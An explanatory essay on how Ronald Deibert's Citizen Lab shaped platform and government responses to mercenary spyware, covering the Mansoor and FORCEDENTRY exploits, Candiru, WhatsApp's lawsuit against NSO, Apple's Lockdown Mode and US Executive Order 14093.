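# Ronald Deibert's influence on government and platform responses to mercenary spyware

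## Who is Ronald Deibert, and how does the Citizen Lab show that a phone was hacked?

Ronald Deibert is a political scientist at the University of Toronto. In 2001 he founded the Citizen Lab, a research group at the university's Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy, and he still directs it. The lab is best known for finding mercenary spyware on the devices of journalists, dissidents and politicians. Mercenary spyware, also called commercial spyware, is software that private companies sell to governments for hacking phones or computers.

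Technology companies and governments have since acted against this trade. Apple sends threat notifications to users it believes mercenary spyware has targeted, and offers Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off features attackers often use but makes the device less convenient. WhatsApp sued NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware. In 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and a second Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List of foreign parties that may receive US goods and technology only under licence. In March 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14093 restricted US agencies' operational use of risky commercial spyware. A European Parliament committee of inquiry, known as PEGA, investigated Pegasus and equivalent spyware from 2022 to 2023. How much Deibert influenced these responses depends first on what his lab can demonstrate.

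### Deibert's part and his colleagues' part

Deibert got the idea for the lab from studying how intelligence agencies use satellites to check compliance with arms control agreements. In an Associated Press interview that the Macau Daily Times reprinted as *‘The world is heading into a pretty dark period’*, he recalled wondering why nobody gathered electronic evidence that way for journalists and human rights activists. A university seemed the right home because it had people with technical skills he lacked, and then the Ford Foundation approached him about a project. The mission statement in Citizen Lab's *Who We Are* still reflects this idea in the phrase "counterintelligence to civil society". Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues (2026), in *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate*, describe a lab that combines political science, law, computer science and area studies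 and works independently of governments and companies.

Deibert's colleagues do most of the technical work, much of it led by Bill Marczak, a computer scientist who spent part of his youth in Bahrain. John Scott-Railton came to the lab after organising ways around internet blackouts during the Arab Spring, and his contacts among activists and journalists put him in a good position to hear about attacks. Sarah McKune and later Siena Anstis brought legal training. In *Ronald Deibert from Citizen Lab on Cyber Surveillance*, Deibert told the podcast Democracy Paradox that his own job is to keep the lights on, keep the group out of trouble and articulate the broader vision. When the lab exposed Pegasus in 2016, Marczak and Scott-Railton wrote the report and Deibert announced it in *Disarming a Cyber Mercenary, Patching Apple Zero Days*. Deibert also co-wrote a report on Serbia with both men in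 October 2026, but his influence is mostly that of the institution he built and directs, together with his own public arguments and policy submissions.

Deibert tells the lab's story in *Chasing Shadows* (February 2025), which the Citizen Lab promoted as a real-life spy thriller. The book is a participant's account, so it is better evidence of what the team did than of how much difference their work made.

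### What the companies sell, and how they defend it

Spyware gets onto a phone through an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw in an app or operating system. The most valuable exploits use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Anstis, Deibert and colleagues (2023), in *Submission of the Citizen Lab*, list three ways to infect a phone: tricking the target into clicking a link, a zero-click attack that needs no action from the owner, or manual installation by someone who has seized the phone. Once installed, Pegasus can read messages (including encrypted ones, which are decrypted on the device), track the phone's location and switch on its microphone and camera. Some products also let the operator plant files to fabricate evidence against the owner.

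The buyers are police forces, intelligence services and other security agencies. Anstis and colleagues cite an estimate that the industry was worth $12 billion in 2022. Few governments used to be able to build such tools themselves, and the companies found that the rest would pay for them.

Deibert reports that the companies defend themselves by saying they sell only to governments, for investigating serious crime and terrorism, and that the clients, not the vendors, operate the software. NSO has also claimed in US courts the immunity that foreign states enjoy. Deibert accepts for the sake of argument that NSO's customers are all governments, but this does little to reassure him, because many of those governments have security agencies that nobody oversees. Anstis and colleagues add that vendors may install the hardware, train the operators and maintain the system, which would keep them involved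 after the sale.

A sharper reply comes from Deibert and McKune (2026), in *Submission of the Citizen Lab*. NSO has claimed that its technology cannot work on phones with US numbers. Deibert and McKune call such blocks a tacit admission that vendors expect misuse and shield the countries that matter to them commercially. I'd put the point more narrowly than they do, if the report allowed it: a

 block on US numbers shows that a vendor can restrict its product by design, not that it knows whom each client is targeting.

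### From a suspicious message to a published finding

Most cases begin with a person who suspects something, perhaps because of a strange text message or, increasingly, a threat notification from Apple. Occasionally the lab finds an infection before it knows whose phone it is. In 2018 its network scans detected an infected phone in Quebec contacting servers that appeared to belong to NSO's Saudi client. Marczak travelled there with a short list of likely targets and found Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident who had clicked on a malicious link. Either way, the lab sees only "slices of things", as Deibert told Democracy Paradox, so it can prove that abuse happens but not what share of all spyware use is abusive.

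Next the researchers examine the message or the device. If a link still works, they can open it on their own phone and capture the spyware, which proves targeting. Only traces on the target's own device give forensic confirmation that the spyware got in. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reports such traces from December 2025 and January 2026 on the iPhone of a protester who had received an Apple notification, though the researchers cautioned that there might have been other infections. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports with high confidence that Pegasus had hacked the rector of the University of Belgrade. For a prosecutor, the researchers had only Apple's notification, which is a strong sign of targeting but not forensic confirmation. A phone without traces may still have been hacked, since vendors design spyware to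 remove them.

Spyware has to send the data it collects to a server, so the lab also looks for these servers. It writes a "fingerprint", a description of the distinctive way a particular server answers requests, and scans the internet for others that answer the same way. A match links an attack to a network, but it isn't enough alone to identify who built the network or who was using it at the time of the attack.

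The researchers identify the company by combining server matches with names left in the code, domain registrations and leaked sales documents. Identifying the government is harder because Pegasus passes stolen data through a chain of intermediate servers to hide the client. The lab usually has to infer the client from who the targets were and who would want to watch them.

If the researchers have captured an exploit, they give it to the software's maker, who can test it independently. A patch then confirms that the flaw was real, but not who exploited it. The lab then publishes its findings, naming victims only with their consent. It often withholds the malicious files to protect continuing investigations, so outsiders can't rerun the whole analysis and have to rely on any second team that saw the same material.

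### The text messages to Ahmed Mansoor

On 10 August 2016, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received a text message promising "new secrets" about torture in Emirati prisons. A similar message came the next day. Mansoor had already been targeted with spyware from two European companies, FinFisher in 2011 and Hacking Team in 2012. Instead of clicking, he forwarded the messages to Marczak, as Deibert (2025) recounts in *‘An Espionage Operation Unfolding in Real Time’*, an excerpt from his book.

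Marczak recognised the domain in Mansoor's messages because it belonged to a network of servers that Citizen Lab had already found, according to *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016). While tracking hackers who targeted critics of the Emirati government, the researchers had come across fake copies of a news site that silently loaded an unfamiliar web address. They fingerprinted the server behind that address, scanned the internet and found 237 like it.

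To link the addresses to NSO, the researchers turned to archived scans, which showed that at least 19 of the 237 had once answered visitors with an oddly formatted redirect to Google. They searched the archive for the same redirect and found 83 addresses that had used it. NSO's own domains pointed to two of these some months later. The gap in time weakens the evidence because internet addresses change hands, and the lab claimed only a strong suspicion of a link to NSO.

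The researchers opened the link on a factory-reset iPhone 5 with the same version of iOS as Mansoor's iPhone 6. After about ten seconds the browser closed, and they watched the phone download spyware. The attack used three previously unknown flaws in sequence to run code in the browser, find the core of the operating system in memory and take control of it. The spyware's files contained several hundred pieces of text with the name "PegasusProtocol". Together with the evidence from the servers, this makes it hard to doubt that the spyware was NSO's.

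The evidence that the Emirati government was responsible is weaker. A broker had paid a million dollars for a comparable set of iPhone exploits in 2015, NSO sold only to governments, and the UAE had targeted Mansoor before. The lab therefore called the government the "likely operator". That wording seems right, because the inference is good but nobody directly observed the operator. The case also doesn't show an infection, since Mansoor never clicked the links.

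Lookout, a mobile security company, examined the same files and agreed that they could be used to take over an iPhone remotely. The researchers contacted Apple on 15 August. Ten days later Apple (2016) released iOS 9.3.5 and credited Citizen Lab and Lookout in its security notice.

### What Deibert asks governments to do

In his 2022 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *Protecting Society From Surveillance Spyware*, Deibert argues that governments should buy only from vendors that meet a human rights standard, with compliance checked by independent oversight and real data. He also wants governments to tighten export controls on companies in their own territory, use existing sanctions powers against the worst offenders, and pass laws that let victims sue both vendors and the governments that hire them.

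By the time the essay appeared, the United States had already listed NSO and Candiru, and WhatsApp and Apple had both sued NSO. Deibert was partly generalising from decisions others had made, so a resemblance between his proposals and official policy is evidence of influence only if the proposal came first.

In 2022, Deibert was sceptical of a worldwide moratorium on spyware sales, which he thought would remain a "rhetorical plea" as long as even one government backed the industry. Yet a moratorium on sale, export, transfer and use was the first of nine recommendations that Anstis and colleagues made to Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians in June 2023. The two positions are just about compatible, because Canada can adopt a moratorium without waiting for Saudi Arabia, and the proposed ban would last only until safeguards existed. The other recommendations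 include an independent body to oversee Canadian agencies' own use of spyware, mandatory human rights checks by vendors, and a "no buy" list, with sanctions aligned with those of the US and the EU.

When Deibert and McKune wrote to the United Nations Working Group on the Use of Mercenaries in March 2026, the emphasis had shifted to the industry's economics. They argue that human rights law treats invasive surveillance as an exception, while companies that depend on selling it need demand to grow. Meanwhile, platforms and victims bear the cost of the security holes. Deibert and McKune suggest that the working group consider limits on the number of active licences a state may hold, compulsory insurance that victims could claim against, and laws that, once misuse is established, force vendors to disclose the flaws they exploit. These options for discussion are less developed than the Canadian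 list.

### Other evidence, and three tests of influence

Other organisations have also produced evidence of spyware use. In July 2021 Amnesty International and Forbidden Stories, a non-profit newsroom in Paris, led the Pegasus Project, in which news organisations investigated a leaked list of phone numbers that they believed NSO's clients had selected. A number on a list is weaker evidence of hacking than traces on a phone, but the list suggested targeting on a larger scale than examining individual phones could show. Amnesty's Security Lab also does its own forensic work, and supported the Serbian investigations in 2026.

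Platforms can see attacks across their own systems that outside researchers can't. Deibert's *Bibliography for Chasing Shadows* lists a 2024 report on the spyware industry by Google's Threat Analysis Group, alongside Amnesty's work. Intelligence agencies may know more, but they publish far less. In 2016, Marczak and Scott-Railton noted earlier press reports that NSO's activities had raised concern among American intelligence officials.

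With so many possible sources, timing alone is poor evidence that the lab caused a decision. Three questions do better:

1. Does the decision's own record, such as a court filing, an official notice or a committee report, cite the lab?
2. Did the people who made the decision use its work, for instance by acting on its technical findings or calling its staff as witnesses?
3. Could other evidence have been enough without it?

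Apple's 2016 patch does well on all three. Apple credited the lab by name and worked from the exploit its researchers had sent. Lookout could not have replaced the lab, because it got the files it analyzed only through the Citizen Lab, which had the link only because Mansoor trusted Marczak. Apple might have found the flaws eventually, but was very unlikely to find them in those ten days. Sanctions and parliamentary inquiries draw on more sources, some of them secret, so the lab may have influenced a decision even if the record doesn't mention it, and a citation alone doesn't show that the lab's work was decisive.

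## How did the evidence change what Apple and WhatsApp do?

In May 2019 WhatsApp itself discovered that attackers could install spyware on a phone just by ringing it through the app. The company fixed the flaw, identified about 1,400 targeted devices, and on 29 October sued NSO over the attack in a federal court in California.

The Citizen Lab got involved after others had discovered the attack, when it offered to help identify which targets belonged to civil society. Its *NSO Group / Q Cyber Technologies* (2019) reports that the researchers found over 100 cases of human rights defenders and journalists being targeted, in at least 20 countries, and helped those people secure their devices. Those cases account for about one in 14 targets, though the true share may be higher because the lab counted only the people it had identified. Its work showed that some of the targets were not the criminals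 and terrorists NSO said its clients pursued.

### How NSO lost

NSO first argued that it couldn't be sued because it had acted as an agent of foreign governments. The trial judge rejected this in July 2020, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed 3-0 in November 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm’s Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021). The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023. The US government's lawyers had advised the Court to decline, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *WhatsApp and Facebook Take the NSO Group to Court*.

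The case then depended on how the attack worked, which Judge Phyllis Hamilton described in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment* (2024). NSO had built a modified version of WhatsApp, the "WhatsApp Installation Server", for its clients. It first exchanged messages with the target's phone through WhatsApp's servers to obtain the phone's precise operating system and memory layout, which an ordinary WhatsApp user can't get. The installation server then sent files that caused the phone to install Pegasus.

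WhatsApp sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and its Californian equivalent. Every user has permission to send messages through WhatsApp, so the question was whether NSO had exceeded that permission by obtaining information it had no right to. NSO argued that the law covers only information taken from the computer a defendant has accessed, and that Pegasus took its information from phones, not from WhatsApp's servers. Hamilton didn't need to decide whether this reading was correct, because the details about each phone had come back to NSO through WhatsApp's servers, which NSO didn't really dispute. NSO had also redesigned Pegasus after WhatsApp fixed the first breach, and she considered this enough to prove intent. On 20 December 2024 she found NSO liable under both laws and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service, which forbid reverse engineering the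 app.

NSO's failure to produce the required code contributed more to this result than the code it offered. The court had ordered NSO to produce code showing everything Pegasus could do, but NSO offered only the contents of a single server, which only Israeli citizens in Israel could view. WhatsApp could show that Pegasus code had passed through its Californian servers 43 times in May 2019, but not how NSO's system chose those servers. As a penalty for NSO's failure to produce the code, Hamilton treated the choice as deliberate, which helped to establish that a Californian court could hear the case.

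In *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*, law professor Asaf Lubin (2025) argues that this limits the ruling's value to other victims, because a vendor that obeyed court orders could still contest jurisdiction. He accepts that the anti-hacking claim didn't depend on the penalty, but the court left open whether a platform can sue when the only information taken came from its users' phones.

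### What the lab's findings did in court

NSO took the Citizen Lab seriously enough to pursue its files, although the lab wasn't a party to the case. In early 2024 NSO asked Hamilton for a letter rogatory, a formal request to a foreign court for help, so that an Ontario court could order the lab to hand over material. It wanted evidence on whether Pegasus had infected the phones and how the lab had decided which targets counted as civil society. NSO said WhatsApp planned to use the lab's testimony on both subjects.

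In her order of 26 March in *WhatsApp Inc. et al v. NSO Group Technologies Limited et al* (2024), Hamilton refused the first part because NSO could get the technical information from WhatsApp, which probably had more of it than the lab did. On the second part, she doubted that the targets' professions mattered to the legal claims and told WhatsApp to explain why it kept mentioning them.

NSO tried again in April, asking for every document about the lab's investigation. The lab's lawyers warned that this would expose people already targeted with Pegasus to further harassment, including from their own governments. Hamilton called the request "plainly overbroad", according to The Intercept's *They Exposed an Israeli Spyware Firm* (2024). She would reconsider only if NSO had evidence that particular people the lab had classified as civil society were involved in crime or terrorism. Deibert welcomed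 the decision. NSO still had thousands of documents about the investigation, which it had already obtained from WhatsApp and its parent company, Meta. The Record reported that Hamilton also refused to give NSO the communications between WhatsApp and the lab from before the lawsuit.

The judge eventually kept the targets' identities and occupations out of the damages trial. When she later considered an injunction, she treated them as 1,400 people "about whom nothing is known". This protected the lab's sources, but it also meant that the lab's main contribution to the WhatsApp case, showing that many targets were journalists and activists, played no part in the award or in the findings of liability, which concerned WhatsApp's servers.

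The lab's work has also reached the appeal through Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with ten other organisations in support of WhatsApp. The brief cites seven Citizen Lab reports, on countries including Mexico, Thailand and Togo, to argue that the ban on NSO serves the public interest. The appeal judges may or may not rely on these reports.

### The award and the ban

In May 2025 the jury awarded WhatsApp the full $444,719 it had asked for as compensation, plus $167,254,000 in punitive damages. That is a ratio of about 376 to 1. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2025), which Hamilton signed on 17 October, explains why she cut it. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, punitive damages can't exceed nine times the compensation unless the financial loss is small and the defendant's behaviour is "particularly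 egregious". Hamilton felt that courts had seen too few cases of smartphone surveillance to say that of NSO. She therefore applied the highest ratio still open to her:

- Compensation: $444,719
- Punitive damages: 9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471
- Total: $4,447,190

The permanent injunction in the same ruling probably matters more to NSO than the money. It forbids NSO to reverse engineer WhatsApp, build technology that interacts with it or open accounts on it, and requires NSO to destroy the code it had developed to do these things. When asked whether the company still worked on getting around WhatsApp's security, NSO's head of research had testified that "this is our business". NSO had said the ban could force it to close.

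The ban covers only WhatsApp, not Meta's other platforms, and it doesn't bind the foreign governments that buy Pegasus. NSO's spokesperson praised the exemption for governments in CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*, while the Citizen Lab's John Scott-Railton predicted that the injunction would seriously reduce the value of NSO's product.

NSO appealed in November 2025. It argued that the injunction threatened its existence, that it couldn't recover destroyed code, and that the order forbade lawful work on tools for authorised government investigations, according to excerpts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal. She saw no strong likelihood that NSO would overturn the finding of liability, because the company had gone far beyond its authorised use of WhatsApp (MLex, 2025). The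 appeal challenges liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The Ninth Circuit was still receiving written arguments in August 2026, when NSO argued that WhatsApp should also lose its award of legal fees if any other part of the judgment was overturned.

### Why WhatsApp couldn't prove that NSO had come back

The injunction became enforceable on 28 January 2026. On 8 June WhatsApp returned to court, asking Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt and impose daily fines that would rise until it complied. The Wire (2026) reports that Meta's investigators had linked at least 23 new accounts and 34 groups to NSO, including a group named "Tests in Guinea 25.02.2026". One account had sent a photograph of a desk mat with NSO's logo. The investigators also attributed two sets of malicious links, sent in February and April, to NSO's infrastructure.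 An NSO customer had sent the February links, but WhatsApp argued that supplying the infrastructure was itself a violation.

All of this rested on a declaration from one Meta investigator, Andrew Blaich. He wrote that the accounts had technical and behavioural signatures that Meta associated with NSO, but he didn't disclose enough for anyone else to check the match. WhatsApp feared that the details would help spyware companies avoid detection.

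On 16 October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. A party alleging contempt needs "clear and convincing evidence", and she wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it gave. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, stresses that Hamilton found only that WhatsApp hadn't proved NSO violated the injunction, not that NSO had obeyed it.

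Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, said that requiring such disclosures would give the industry "complete impunity" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp had made a related complaint in June that NSO hides its connection to its operations and then benefits from the resulting doubt. Both have a point, but if a court punished a company based on matches it couldn't examine, the company would have no real way to show that the investigator was wrong. Filing the details under seal would keep them from the public, though usually not from NSO's lawyers.

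Secrecy hurt WhatsApp, as it hurt NSO in 2024 when NSO kept its code from the court, although NSO was defying an order and WhatsApp was not. Independent forensic work might help WhatsApp next time, because a malicious link that an outside lab has captured and analysed can support an attribution without revealing how WhatsApp spots suspicious accounts.

### The exploit that the lab gave to Apple

Apple faced the same conflict in its own case against NSO, but that case had started from the Citizen Lab's work. In March 2021 the lab's researchers examined a Saudi activist's phone and found that Pegasus had infected it. When they later re-examined a backup of the phone, they noticed files labelled as GIF images that were not GIFs. The files exploited a flaw in how Apple's software processed images, which allowed a message to infect the phone. The lab called this zero-click attack FORCEDENTRY.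 It sent the files to Apple on 7 September, and six days later Apple released a fix in iOS 14.8 and credited the lab.

As with the patch after Ahmed Mansoor's messages in 2016, the lab's influence here is easy to establish.

Apple went much further on 23 November 2021, when it sued NSO over FORCEDENTRY and asked the court to ban NSO from using any Apple product. It also said it would notify users it believed state-sponsored attackers had targeted. It promised $10 million, plus any damages it won, to organisations that research and oppose cyber-surveillance, and offered the Citizen Lab free technical help. In its announcement, Apple praised the lab's work and quoted Deibert in support of the suit.

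That makes a strong case that the lab contributed to the lawsuit, but the case that it contributed to the notifications is weaker. Apple announced them alongside the suit, but the Pegasus Project had drawn worldwide attention to the issue that July, and WhatsApp had already shown in 2019 that a platform could warn people it believed were targets.

Apple asked the court to dismiss its own suit in September 2024, three months before WhatsApp won on liability. Apple feared that the disclosures required in the case would expose security information and hamper its work against spyware. According to Lubin, it also argued that the industry had grown so much that even a complete victory over NSO would achieve less than in 2021, because other vendors could carry on. WhatsApp's later victory makes the withdrawal look premature, but its failure in October 2026 suggests that Apple's worry about disclosure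 was realistic.

### What Lockdown Mode does

Apple announced Lockdown Mode in July 2022 and released it that September. Apple intends it for the few people who might be targeted with mercenary spyware. It reduces the number of places where an attacker can look for a flaw, whereas most security measures fix particular flaws. It blocks most types of message attachment other than images, turns off link previews and some complex web features, and refuses FaceTime calls from people the user hasn't called before. It also blocks wired connections to a locked phone.

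The lab had repeatedly shown how attackers abused features like these, but that doesn't establish that it asked for Lockdown Mode or shaped its design. Deibert did have a formal role in a related project, as a member of the committee advising on how to spend Apple's $10 million. The July 2022 announcement named him alongside Apple's head of security engineering.

Later Citizen Lab cases gave some evidence that Lockdown Mode works. In April 2023 the lab described an NSO exploit that attacked iPhones partly through the software that controls smart-home devices. For a short time, phones in Lockdown Mode displayed a warning when someone attempted this attack. NSO may then have found a way to suppress the warning, but the researchers did not see the attack succeed against a phone in Lockdown Mode. In September 2023 they found another NSO zero-click exploit, BLASTPASS, on the phone of someone working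 for a Washington-based civil society organisation. Apple's engineers told them that Lockdown Mode would have blocked it.

Both findings are encouraging, but neither comes from a controlled test. The lab could have missed successful attacks that left no traces, and the assurance about BLASTPASS came from Apple, which makes the product.

### How a warning becomes evidence

In its threat notifications, Apple suggests where to find help but doesn't explain what prompted the warning, for the same reason that WhatsApp withheld its methods from Hamilton. The user needs to have the phone examined to learn which company's spyware was involved or whether the attack succeeded.

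In the investigation of Paragon, another Israeli spyware company, information moved in both directions. The Citizen Lab mapped servers it linked to Paragon's spyware, Graphite, and gave the details to Meta because it suspected that attackers were using WhatsApp. According to the lab, Meta called the details pivotal to its own investigation. WhatsApp then found and blocked a zero-click attack, and in January 2025 it warned about 90 people. Some of them took their phones to the lab, which in March reported traces of Graphite on Android phones belonging to people in Italy who worked with migrants.

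Apple's notices extended the case to iPhones. In April 2025, Apple warned a group of users, including the Italian journalist Ciro Pellegrino and another European journalist who chose to remain anonymous. In June, the lab found forensic evidence of Graphite on both journalists' phones. The same iMessage account had contacted both, which suggested that a single Paragon customer had targeted them. Apple told the researchers that it had already fixed the flaw in iOS 18.3.1. The findings mattered beyond the individual victims because Paragon had presented itself as a more responsible vendor than NSO.

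The lab was involved much earlier in the process than it had been in 2019. Its scans helped WhatsApp find the attack, WhatsApp's warnings led people to the lab, and the lab found evidence on their phones that neither it nor WhatsApp could have obtained alone. This shows influence on WhatsApp's practice better than the lawsuit does, although the account of how much the scans helped comes from the lab.

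In 2026, the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, documented that Apple had sent its notices to at least 14 people in the student movement and civil society, as well as an opposition member of parliament. SHARE noted that the targeting came as local elections on 29 March approached. It worked with the Citizen Lab, which examined the student protester's iPhone and found that Pegasus had infected it through iMessage without the protester clicking anything. The researchers believe Apple had fixed the flaw by iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025. That was about eight months before the infection, so the phone had probably not received the update.

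Rade Bajić, the prosecutor in the Citizen Lab's October report, had investigated official corruption. Unlike the rector of the University of Belgrade, he has only Apple's notice as evidence. Apple keeps the basis for that notice secret, so a judge who wanted more than one investigator's declaration from WhatsApp would probably want more evidence from Bajić too.

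## How far did the evidence move the US government?

On 3 November 2021 the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding NSO and Candiru to its Entity List, without publishing its evidence. Governments can often act this way, so they do not face the choice WhatsApp faced in court. Judging the Citizen Lab's part in the decision therefore requires comparing Commerce's stated reasons with what outsiders already knew.

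### What the listing does

Firms need a licence to supply NSO or Candiru with any goods, software or technology subject to US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) allows no exceptions and sets a "presumption of denial", so a firm applying to sell NSO an American server should expect a refusal.

The listing restricts what can be supplied to NSO and the other listed companies, but it doesn't stop anyone from buying their tools. The Record's *US sanctions four companies selling hacking tools, including NSO Group & Candiru* (2021) incorrectly reported that American companies and agencies would need a licence to buy them. The listing also doesn't freeze the companies' assets or forbid all dealings with them, as SpyLedger's *Mercenary spyware* (2026) points out. That gap mattered when NSO found American buyers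 in 2025.

A committee drawn from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury made the decision. It needed only a reasonable belief that the companies were involved, or posed a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. It didn't have to prove that any particular phone had been hacked.

Commerce explained the listing in a few sentences and named no sources. It said it had "evidence" that both companies supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it against officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. It added that such tools had helped authoritarian governments pursue dissidents abroad, and it presented the listing as part of President Biden's effort to put human rights at the centre of foreign policy.

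NSO said it was "dismayed" and would seek a reversal of the decision, arguing that its technology served American interests by preventing terrorism and crime. It defended its compliance programme by saying it had ended contracts with government agencies that misused its products, and so admitted that clients had misused Pegasus.

The US government penalised NSO within a few months of the FBI ending a pilot of the company's Pegasus spyware, so NSO had some reason to be surprised. The pilot ran from late 2020 until the middle of 2021, according to New York Times reporting cited in Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026).

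### Why Candiru is the clearer case

By November 2021, the Citizen Lab had been publishing on Pegasus for five years, WhatsApp had sued NSO, and the Pegasus Project had been front-page news that July. Any of this public evidence might have persuaded the Commerce Department, as might intelligence that nobody outside the government has seen.

Candiru was far more obscure. The press had obtained a sales proposal to monitor ten devices at once for €16 million, and a researcher at the security company Kaspersky had named likely customers. But the Citizen Lab's researchers knew of no public analysis of Candiru's Windows spyware before they published their own in July 2021.

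Citizen Lab's *Hooking Candiru* (2021) used a mistake by the spyware company Candiru to trace its servers. A certificate, the credential a server presents to identify itself, contained an email address at a domain the researchers could tie to Candiru. They built fingerprints starting from the servers that had used the certificate, and eventually attributed 764 domain names to Candiru and its customers with "moderate-high confidence". Some names imitated Amnesty International, the Black Lives Matter movement and the United Nations.

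Internet traffic data then helped the lab find a computer it suspected was infected. The owner, a politically active person in Western Europe, let the researchers copy the hard drive, and they extracted Candiru's spyware from the copy. They worked on it with Microsoft, which discovered two Windows flaws that the spyware exploited and fixed both on 13 July. Microsoft also observed at least 100 victims in ten places, including Spain, the United Kingdom, Iran, Yemen and Singapore. The victims included human rights defenders, dissidents, journalists, activists and politicians.

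That count came from Microsoft, and the lab recovered the spyware from only one victim. But their evidence was complementary, since the lab could identify whose spyware it was and Microsoft could see how widely customers were using it. Google also provided some support. The day before the lab published, Google had named nine websites used in attacks on its Chrome browser, and eight of them matched one of the lab's fingerprints for Candiru. Outsiders couldn't check the match because the lab kept that fingerprint secret so it could continue tracking the company.

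Commerce listed Candiru less than four months later. The Record explained the decision by pointing to the reports by Microsoft and the Citizen Lab. The lab's work probably contributed, since it's hard to see what else in public view would have led Commerce to list such a little-known company alongside NSO, but the official record doesn't confirm this. Commerce mentioned businesspeople and embassy workers, who don't appear in the lab's summary of Candiru's victims. They may have been NSO's victims, since Commerce gave one set of reasons for both companies, or Commerce may have had its own evidence.

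Deibert cited the decision in a later post as a sign that some officials "appear to be waking up to the threat". He didn't claim it as his lab's achievement.

### The hacking of American officials

On 3 December 2021, a month after the listing, Reuters reported that attackers had used Pegasus against phones at the US State Department. The lab's John Scott-Railton later put the reported number of hacked officials at nine or more. TechCrunch, quoted in Tsai's *NSO Group Acquired*, counted about a dozen targets. NSO claimed that Pegasus couldn't attack US phone numbers, but such a limit would have done little to protect these people, because many American officials abroad have to use foreign numbers.

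TechCrunch places the listing soon after NSO was caught targeting the officials, but the public learned of the listing first. Commerce may have already known about the targeting when it made the listing. Its reference to "embassy workers" is consistent with that, but it didn't say which country's embassies it meant.

In *John Scott-Railton Delivers Testimony to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, Scott-Railton (2022) told Congress that the hacks seem to have gone undetected until Apple investigated the FORCEDENTRY exploit. The Citizen Lab had sent Apple the exploit, which came from a Saudi activist's phone, in September 2021. If the account is right, an investigation on behalf of one activist exposed espionage against the United States that its own agencies had missed. The account deserves some caution because Scott-Railton is a Citizen Lab researcher and relied on a news story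 with unnamed sources, but the order of events is consistent with it.

Scott-Railton gave this evidence on 27 July 2022, at a hearing on foreign commercial spyware as a threat to US national security. Carine Kanimba, who had been targeted with Pegasus while campaigning for her father's release from prison in Rwanda, was also invited to testify. Scott-Railton described abuses in Thailand, Poland, El Salvador and Mexico, but he tailored his argument to an intelligence committee. When the lab examined all the targeting it could see from a single exploit over a given period, a substantial part appeared to be governments spying on one another. The lab had also warned the British government about infections at the Foreign Office and in the networks of 10 Downing Street.

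Among other requests, Deibert asked Congress to stop federal agencies from doing business with problem companies. He called federal contracts "the ultimate prize" for defence contractors and their investors, so losing that market would hurt vendors immediately.

### Two tests for government use

Eight months later, on 27 March 2023, Biden signed an order that came close to this. *Executive Order 14093* (2023) bars federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that fails either of two tests.

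1. It must not pose "significant counterintelligence or security risks to the United States Government". Spyware may fail this test if a foreign government or person has used it to try to break into US government devices, or if its vendor is under the control of a foreign government that spies on the United States.
2. It must not pose "significant risks of improper use by a foreign government or foreign person". Spyware may fail if any product from the same vendor has helped a foreign government to intimidate journalists, activists or political opponents. Selling to governments that engage in systematic repression, according to credible reports in the State Department's annual human rights review, also counts against a vendor.

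Before an agency can use a product, a senior official must certify that the product passes both tests. For the Department of Homeland Security, that official is the secretary. The agency must then inform the president's national security adviser and wait up to seven days. The official can waive the ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances if there is no feasible alternative. Agencies must also consider whether the vendor has tried to correct the problem, for instance by cancelling a client's contract.

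The order is narrower than a ban on spyware. Agencies may use any commercial product that meets its conditions, and Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023) notes that the order doesn't cover spyware the government builds itself or any use by state and local authorities. The order applies to American vendors as well as foreign ones, which CircleID's *Biden Administration Bans Federal Agencies From Using Commercial Spyware* (2023) says was meant to give companies no incentive to relocate to the United States.

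Scott-Railton made his proposal before the order was issued, which counts in favour of influence. But a senior official told reporters that the order came from a year-long effort that had found "a significant gap" in guidance to agencies, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *White House order sets restrictions on U.S. government use of commercial spyware*. That would mean the work began around March 2022, about four months before Scott-Railton testified. Congress had also already provided for a list of problem contractors in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. The testimony may have strengthened the order or shaped its details, but it can't have started the process.

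The hacking of American officials probably did more to get the order signed than the abuses against activists did. The order's title limits it to spyware that "Poses Risks to National Security", and its opening section mentions attacks on US personnel before it mentions dissidents. The Citizen Lab had been documenting abuses against activists since Ahmed Mansoor's case in 2016, but the FBI still tried Pegasus. The comparison is imperfect because the administration also changed in January 2021 and the Pegasus Project appeared that July.

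But concern for American officials doesn't explain the second test. A vendor can fail it because a client spied on journalists in its own country, even if the vendor's spyware was never used on an American phone. The Citizen Lab and Amnesty had spent years proving this kind of abuse, and the test is the part of US policy that most clearly reflects the human rights evidence.

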